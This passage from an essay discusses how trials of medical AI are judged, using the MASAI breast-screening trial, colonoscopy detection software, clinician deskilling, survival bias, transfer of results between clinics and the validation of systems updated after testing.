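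### A trial that measured a later outcome

A breast screening trial went further. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main result of the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomized about 106,000 women. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI system was used to decide whether one or two radiologists should read it and to help them find suspicious areas. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between scheduled screenings. This is closer to patients' health than a count of cancers found at screening, because it includes the cancers that screening missed.

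In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant (ratio 0.88, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that AI-supported screening is not worse than the standard by more than a set margin. The researchers set the margin at 20%, so the upper end of the confidence interval had to be below 1.20, and it was. They can conclude that AI support is unlikely to raise the rate of interval cancers by as much as 20%, but not that it lowers the rate, because the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The weaker conclusion is still useful, since AI cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

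The rates amount to roughly 82 interval cancers in one group and 93 in the other. If the true reduction is 12%, a trial would need almost 590,000 women per group, far more than this one had, to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

The trial did find a significant difference in sensitivity, which was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Sensitivity here is the share of cancers found at screening, out of all those found at screening or in the interval afterward. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. If interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, the extra detections alone would have raised sensitivity to about 78%. Most of the improvement therefore comes from finding more cancers at screening, and the rest from having fewer afterward.

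Some of the additional cancers would probably have shown up at a later screening, so finding them early may have helped, but others might never have caused harm. Sánchez notes that the researchers did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, so overtreatment remains an open question here too.

### How the software changed care

If MASAI had shown a clear fall in interval cancers, we could not tell from that result alone whether the marks on the images had helped, or whether radiologists had used the time they saved to look harder at difficult cases. Genin and Grote think any AI trial should be able to show how, if at all, the AI changed decisions about diagnosis or treatment.

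In 2007, the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued that statistical evidence for a causal claim in the health sciences always needs support from a plausible biological mechanism, such as a drug molecule blocking a receptor. Genin and Grote adapt this argument to medical AI. Biology and anatomy can't explain how an AI tool changed what staff do, so they ask instead for an "institutional and procedural pathway".

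Their first proposal is to build statistical models that predict clinicians' decisions in each group, and then compare the models. Let D be 1 if a doctor books another colonoscopy within three years and 0 if not, and let X stand for what the doctor knew about the patient before the examination. The researchers estimate

P(D = 1 | X, with AI) − P(D = 1 | X, without AI).

The researchers might find that doctors book early follow-up for 14% of younger patients with no history of polyps when using the software, and for 8% without it. For patients who have had large adenomas, the figure might be 60% either way. The extra follow-up would then go to the patients with the least to gain from it. X should contain only facts recorded before the examination. If the researchers compared only patients with detected polyps, the two groups would no longer be alike, because the software affects whose polyps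 are detected.

Such a model can show where care changed but not why. To explain the change, Genin and Grote suggest sociological and ethnographic work, in which researchers observe how people do their jobs. An observer might learn that endoscopists remove everything the software marks because they fear being blamed for leaving something behind. Genin and Grote also want qualitative studies of the relationship between clinicians and patients. Faster diagnosis could make care less personal, and a patient whose doctor relies heavily on the software may suspect that it is in charge.

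The assessment for NICE lists some work in this direction. Researchers in the British COLO-DETECT trial of GI Genius interviewed endoscopists, nurses and unit managers. Another British study of the same product surveyed 89 endoscopists online. Interviews and surveys show what staff remember and believe, which may differ from what they did. Two American surveys asked 508 and 112 patients about AI before ordinary colonoscopies, so the answers reflect expectations rather than experience of AI-assisted care. The NICE committee still wanted more evidence on how the software changes follow-up, surveillance intervals, and the removal and testing of polyps.

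Genin and Grote say that showing better patient outcomes is not enough, and that researchers should also try to identify the mechanism. This would be too strict as a condition for using a tool. If a large, unbiased trial showed fewer deaths, a hospital similar to those in the trial would have good reason to adopt the software before anyone understood the mechanism. Knowing the mechanism is more valuable when a trial finds no benefit. In the example at the start of this section, if doctors had acted on 3% of the changed diagnoses instead of 30%, the gain would have been 0.06 points and the trial would almost certainly have missed it. Researchers would then need to find out why doctors disregarded the new diagnoses, since a more accurate algorithm would hardly help.

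### Validation and explanation

Other writers have debated whether clinicians may rely on software whose reasoning nobody can follow. Deborah Mayo's *The AI/ML Wars* quotes a 2021 article by Ghassemi and colleagues, who argue for rigorous validation across diverse populations instead of explanations of individual outputs. They compare such software to acetaminophen, which doctors trust because of many RCTs, although scientists still disagree about how it works.

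Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, uses "Validation View" for the position that a clinician is justified in using an opaque system if it has passed the standards of safety and reliability that apply to drugs and devices. Holm cites a 2019 article by Alex John London in connection with this view. On the rival Explanation View, the clinician also needs an explanation of why the system produced a particular output.

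Critics doubt that the available explanations are good enough. A heat map shows which part of an image influenced the software's output, but not which features of that part did. Clinicians may assume the software responded to whatever they themselves find suspicious, and so wrongly feel confirmed in their judgment. Holm replies that written explanations could supply some of the missing information, and that simplified models, such as the ideal gas law, can explain even when they are not strictly accurate.

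Holm's main argument is about shared decisions, in which doctor and patient weigh the options together. In an example from Bjerring and Busch, an opaque system ranks the removal of both breasts first among treatments for a woman with breast cancer. Her doctor can tell her that the system is usually right, but can't explain why this operation is likely to be better for her than the alternatives. Holm thinks this leaves her without information she needs for an informed choice.

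A defender of validation could answer that doctors prescribe drugs without knowing exactly how they work. But if a trial has compared two drugs, a doctor can at least tell the patient how people fared on each. A trial of a ranking system might show only that patients do better on average when doctors follow its rankings, which gives this woman little to weigh against her own priorities. Holm's argument therefore seems sound for systems that recommend treatments, but it is weaker for CADe, because the endoscopist can inspect the marked spot and a laboratory can examine the tissue. Holm accepts that validation alone may be enough for some decisions.

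Explaining an output is different from explaining how the software changed care. A heat map may show why the software marked a patch of bowel, but not why the patient had another colonoscopy a year later. Researchers could trace the events leading to that colonoscopy in detail even if the algorithm stayed opaque. Genin and Grote's demand for a pathway is therefore compatible with the Validation View, and tracing one could be part of a thorough validation.

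Genin and Grote favor software that explains its reasoning, because clinicians who understand that reasoning can resolve disagreements with the software by ordinary clinical argument. In 2021 they noted that no medical AI trial had tested whether explanations make the software more helpful. Researchers could test this by giving every clinician the same software and randomizing whether it shows its reasons. Such a trial would show whether explanations improve decisions, but it could not settle whether doctors owe patients an explanation.

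## Judging whether a trial's result holds elsewhere and later

Even if a trial correctly estimates the effect of an AI tool on an outcome that matters, the result may not hold in another hospital or a few years later. Genin and Grote give several reasons. Clinicians behave differently while a tool is new to them, and later they may rely on it too much. The clinicians who succeed them may be less skilled, and many clinics lack the equipment the tool needs. The paper describes these problems but does not develop a theory of distribution shift, the general term for a difference between the data used to build or test a model and the data it receives in use. Genin and Grote's later work on reliability and robustness does more to develop such a theory.

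### New tools and familiar ones

Clinicians in a trial work with an unproven AI system. Genin and Grote think these clinicians may watch it critically or concentrate harder because they feel they are competing with it, which would give the AI group a temporary advantage. But clinicians new to the system also don't know its limits, how severely it grades disease or how to read its probabilities, which would hold the AI group back. A short trial could therefore overestimate or underestimate the system's long-term benefit.

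Suppose software adds 9 points to ADR in the first month, while endoscopists are unusually vigilant, and 4 points in every later month. A one-month trial would show a gain of 9 points, while a twelve-month trial would show an average gain of 4.4. Genin and Grote recommend running trials for longer than a few weeks and tracking how the difference between the groups changes, which here would show the drop from 9 points to 4.

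But a long trial does not guarantee much practice. In *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting*, Maas, Rath and colleagues (2024) tested CADe for almost two years at seven hospitals in Europe and Canada. They suggest that the trial's length may have weakened the effect of being observed. But the 14 endoscopists used the software in only 250 of the analyzed colonoscopies, about 18 each, after at least five for training. That is less than one a month, and people who use a tool so rarely may never get used to it.

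Once a hospital has adopted a tool, its staff treat it as proven. Genin and Grote expect that staff may then learn to ignore it or come to over-rely on it. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that imitates how trust grows. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

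Those numbers probably overstate the danger in practice, since clinical software is wrong much less often and no patient's health was at stake in the experiment. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the first ten cases, but it gives reason to doubt that experience alone protects against over-reliance.

### Patients whom the software turns away

In eleven clinics in Thailand, Google Health deployed the algorithm for detecting diabetic retinopathy that Gulshan's team had published in 2016. Emma Beede and colleagues reported on the deployment in 2020. As Genin and Grote recount, the system accepted only high-quality photographs, to protect its accuracy. Staff often worked in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of their photographs. Clinics asked the affected patients to come back another day. Poor internet connections also interfered with uploads.

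Genin and Grote use this study, which was not an RCT, to explain what they call survival bias. In a trial, patients at well-equipped clinics would be more likely to stay in the AI group to the end. They would probably also be richer, so they might do better regardless of the software. Randomization cannot prevent this bias because patients are lost after they have been assigned to groups.

Take a hypothetical trial in which AI has no effect and the system rejects the photographs of 20% of patients. Good outcomes occur in 70% of patients with acceptable photographs and 50% of the others. A per-protocol analysis compares only the patients who completed the procedure as planned. If the researchers drop the rejected patients from the AI group, 70% of those who remain have a good outcome. The comparison group still contains both kinds of patient, because nobody there needed an acceptable photograph,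 so its rate is

0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 50% = 66%.

The useless software appears to help by 4 points. An intention-to-treat analysis, which keeps all patients in the group they were assigned to, gives 66% in both groups. Genin and Grote want researchers to report both analyses if possible and to justify their choice if they report only one.

Intention-to-treat analysis also includes the outcomes of patients whom the software turns away. Suppose the AI raises good outcomes from 70% to 75% among patients with acceptable photographs. The AI group's overall rate is then 70%, a gain of 4 points instead of 5. If being sent home also delays treatment, so that only 40% of rejected patients do well, the gain shrinks to 2 points. The analysis is unbiased for the clinics in the trial, but its result depends on their equipment, so a hospital with better lighting could expect a larger gain. The analysis also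 requires outcomes for patients who never came back, who are the hardest to follow.

Another solution is to photograph everyone first and randomize only the patients with usable photographs. The result would then apply only to such patients.

Maas and colleagues faced a milder version of the problem. They excluded 84 of their 581 patients after randomization, mostly because the bowel was not clean enough or its cleanliness had not been recorded. The two groups had similar losses (38 of 288 with CADe and 46 of 293 without), and an analysis of all 581 patients gave a similar result. Patients clean their bowels before the software is switched on, so it could have had little effect on who was excluded. Maas and colleagues still suggest that future trials randomize patients only once the endoscope has reached the far end of the large bowel.

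### Whether clinicians lose skill

Genin and Grote warn that junior clinicians who rely on AI may never reach the mastery of their seniors. The clinicians using the software would then be less able to question it than those who tested it. Most of the evidence so far concerns the related question of deskilling, which is whether endoscopists lose skill they already have.

A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, compared colonoscopies performed without AI before and after four Polish centers introduced computer-aided detection (CADe). The 19 experienced endoscopists found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before and 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). An association remained after statistical adjustment. But because the study compared two periods, a change in the kinds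 of patients or a seasonal difference could account for some or all of the fall.

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies at three Norwegian clinics. Each endoscopist worked first without CADe, then with it, then without it again. The inexperienced ones had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the study and the experienced ones more than 1,000. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, rather than ADR.

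| Endoscopists | Before CADe | With CADe | After CADe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Pedersen and colleagues conclude that the inexperienced endoscopists neither gained nor lost unaided skill. Their statistical model, which allows for differences between endoscopists, gives an odds ratio of 1.03 for the last phase against the first (95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34). The group's final rate suggests that they kept part of their gain, but three of the seven did only 56 colonoscopies between them in the last phase, and all three had started with below-average rates. If every endoscopist had done the same share of the group's work as in the first phase, the final rate would have been about 30%.

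The odds ratio for the experienced group was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12). The lower limit corresponds to a fall of about 5 points, so the study does not rule out a moderate loss of skill. The phases also ran in a fixed order, so by the last phase the inexperienced endoscopists had on average 17 more months of practice than in the first, which could have hidden some deskilling.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the Polish endoscopists were still using CADe for other patients when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Deskilling may therefore be real but temporary. The choice of measure could also matter, since endoscopists who became worse only at spotting the smallest polyps would show a lower ADR but the same detection of polyps of 5 mm or more. The experienced Norwegians also did not measurably benefit from the software,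 so they may never have depended on it.

Neither study randomized exposure to AI or followed people who had learned colonoscopy with it from the start. Researchers could test Genin and Grote's prediction by randomizing beginners to train with or without CADe and later testing everyone both with and without it.

If deskilling occurs, it would also distort later trials. Suppose endoscopists find adenomas in 34% of patients with CADe and 28% without it, and years of routine use then lower the unaided rate to 22%. A new trial would show a gain of 12 points instead of 6, even though patients examined with the software would be no better off than before.

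### Why some later colonoscopy trials found almost no gain

The average effect of CADe across trials is clearly positive. *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* describes a 2024 meta-analysis of 44 RCTs in which ADR rose from 36.7% to 44.7%. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* pools 48 trials with 38,986 patients and estimates relative gains of 15% to 26% for three products.

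Results vary much more between individual trials. A 2020 trial by Repici and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, found one of the largest gains. Project CAD, a trial in several Asia-Pacific countries, found almost no gain. Its results appear in *Late‐breaking trials in IBD* (2025), a collection of conference abstracts.

| Trial | ADR without CADe | ADR with CADe | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
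| Pu Wang's team, 2019 | 20.3% | 29.1% | 8.8 |
| Repici and colleagues | 40.4% | 54.8% | 14.4 |
| Maas and colleagues | 37.7% | 38.4% | 0.7 |
| Project CAD | 53.9% | 54.7% | 0.8 |

Maas and colleagues used the 2019 result from China to choose their sample size, expecting an adenoma detection rate of 18% without the software and 27% with it. But their endoscopists, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found adenomas in more than twice the expected share of patients without the software. This left the trial too small to determine whether the software raised the detection rate. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 7.8 percentage points to a gain of 9.3, which includes the average gain in the meta-analysis. Project CAD analyzed 1,373 people, and its interval, from a loss of about 4.5 points to a gain of about 6, excludes that average gain.

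Both teams point to the high detection rates in their comparison groups, which left the software less room to improve detection. This explanation is plausible but not sufficient, because Repici and colleagues found the largest gain in the table despite a comparison rate of 40.4%. The trials also differed in their software, patients and endoscopists, and four trials are too few to separate the effects of these differences.

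The software may still have helped endoscopists find sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that are hard to see and can also become cancer. Endoscopists using CADe found more of these lesions in both near-null trials. In Project CAD, they found them in 9.0% of patients with CADe and 6.0% without. Endoscopists who had done at least 10,000 colonoscopies showed no such gain. These were secondary outcomes, so they are weaker evidence than the main results.

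Another trial suggests that the effect of CADe depends on the type of patient. Hsu, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, studied 1,356 people in Taiwan and found that ADR with CADe was non-inferior to ADR without it. Detection rose significantly only among people whose stool test had found blood, and another trial would have to confirm this because the subgroup analysis was exploratory. The extra adenomas were mostly tiny, and they led to more frequent follow-up under American guidelines.

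### Applying a result to a different clinic

A good result in one place is, by itself, weak evidence about another, and this is easiest to see for a model's accuracy. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) give sufficient conditions for estimating a model's average error on new cases from a test score. The conditions are that the test data are independent of the model, that the cases are independent draws from a single distribution, and that there are enough of them. A new hospital usually violates the second condition because its patients and equipment differ, so any conclusion about that hospital needs further assumptions.

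The condition can also stop holding over time. Ratti and Zuchowski (2026), in *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?*, recount an example from a 2023 article by Grote and the philosopher Timo Freiesleben. A model learns to recognize COVID-19 from symptoms such as cough and loss of smell. The virus then mutates, those symptoms become less common among infected people, and the model performs worse although nobody has changed it. Its users could anticipate the problem only if they knew which symptoms it relied on.

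For the effect of an AI tool, the simplest correction is reweighting. Researchers estimate the effect separately in each subgroup and then average the estimates using the new clinic's proportions. In Pedersen and colleagues' study, the raw difference between the first two phases was +7.6 points for inexperienced endoscopists and −1.6 points for experienced ones. If inexperienced staff do a share w of a clinic's colonoscopies, the predicted effect is

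w × 7.6 + (1 − w) × (−1.6).

A clinic where they do 20% of the work could expect a gain of 0.2 points, and one where they do 80% could expect 5.8 points. The study's overall gain of 1.8 points would be too high an estimate for the first clinic and too low for the second.

The prediction treats the raw differences as effects of the software, although the researchers did not randomize the phases. The difference for experienced endoscopists was not statistically significant, and if the true effect on them is zero, the two predictions become 1.5 and 6.1 points. The method also assumes that inexperienced endoscopists in the new clinic would gain as much as these seven Norwegians did, with the same software and similar patients. It cannot estimate the effect on a group that nobody has studied, such as the future clinicians, trained with AI from the beginning, who worry Genin and Grote.

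Ratti and Zuchowski give a broader account of what a hospital should compare. They cite Genin and Grote on the calls for more RCTs, and take those calls as a sign that people want to judge AI by roughly the standards of drug development. Their model comes from Alex John London and Jonathan Kimmelman, who argue that a drug is useful only together with information about dose, suitable patients and expected outcomes, and who call this package an intervention ensemble. Ratti and Zuchowski propose a similar package for AI, covering the conditions under which the system works (including its users, hardware and input data), its measured performance (including in subgroups) and its purpose.

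They call a system "ensemble-reliable" if it consistently gives adequate outputs in its original context, and "use-reliable" if it does so in a new one. A well-documented package helps a hospital judge use-reliability by letting it check whether its own conditions fall within the recorded limits. The package should cover details such as the Thai clinics' lighting and internet connections.

The purpose matters because an accurate output can be unsuitable for a particular use. Ratti and Zuchowski discuss a model that predicted that patients with asthma were unlikely to die of pneumonia. The prediction reflected the intensive treatment that hospitals gave these patients, so using it to decide who needed treatment would have been dangerous.

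This account helps identify a poor match but doesn't specify how similar two hospitals must be. It also defines reliability by the system's outputs. CADe could mark polyps equally well in two hospitals but improve detection in only one, because the endoscopists in the other already find those polyps. Genin and Grote's questions about clinicians would therefore apply even to a system that was reliable in both.

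### Systems that change after testing

All of this assumes that the new clinic gets the same system. Genin and Grote leave open how to validate systems that keep learning after the trial. They worry that such a system could treat groups of patients fairly during validation but develop a bias later, when it would be hard to detect. Even conventional products change. Maas and colleagues used two versions of their CADe software in one trial.

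Generative AI makes the problem more common. According to *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, half of 74 trial reports concerned off-the-shelf products, which companies may update often without publicly recording the changes. Only 17 of the 74 reports gave full information about the version. The reviewers required an answer to every applicable sub-question, so some of the other reports did name a model. But a name such as "GPT-4" is not enough to identify what the researchers tested, because one product name can cover several versions that perform differently.

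Besides the model's version, readers need to know its settings and its system prompt, the standing instructions that shape its answers. Only 20 reports gave the system prompt. The review describes a simulation that shows the effect of one setting, "temperature", which controls how much the output varies. Researchers submitted four emergency cases to GPT-4o 250 times each at five temperature levels. With physical examination data included, accuracy for the leading diagnosis fell from 100% at the lowest level to 89.4% at the highest. None of the 72 reports to which the question applied fully described how the researchers handled poor or missing input, the problem that undermined the Thai deployment.

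The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorize a medical device together with a "predetermined change control plan" for later changes to it. The FDA's final guidance of December 2024 asks manufacturers to describe the intended changes, explain how they will develop and test them, and assess the benefits and risks. A manufacturer can then make the changes covered by the plan without a new submission for each one. Such a plan suits scheduled updates to a CADe product better than unannounced changes to a general-purpose chatbot.

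Repeating a large RCT for every version and hospital would be impossible, so the practical alternative is local validation, in which a hospital tests the system on its own recent patients. The Epic Sepsis Model shows why this is worthwhile. Hundreds of American hospitals were using it to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Sánchez reports that in a later check of 38,455 hospitalizations, the model missed two thirds of sepsis cases and about 88% of its alerts were false. Individual doctors could hardly have worked this out, because they see alerts one patient at a time.

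Small hospitals will get less precise estimates. If a model detects a third of sepsis cases, a hospital with 100 cases can estimate that share to within about 9 percentage points, but a hospital with 20 cases can estimate it only to within about 21. Small hospitals could pool their data, provided their patients and equipment are similar.

Local validation shows whether the model is accurate, but not whether clinicians make better decisions with it. An update to CADe could find more polyps on recorded video but raise so many false alarms that endoscopists start to ignore it. Routine updates that barely change the alerts probably need only local validation, repeated as patients and equipment change. A new trial is more clearly justified when an update changes what clinicians see or do, or when a different group of clinicians will use the system. It doesn't always have to be a large trial with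 an unassisted group. A hospital could randomize patients between the old and new versions, which would show whether the update helps, but not whether either version is still better than working without AI.
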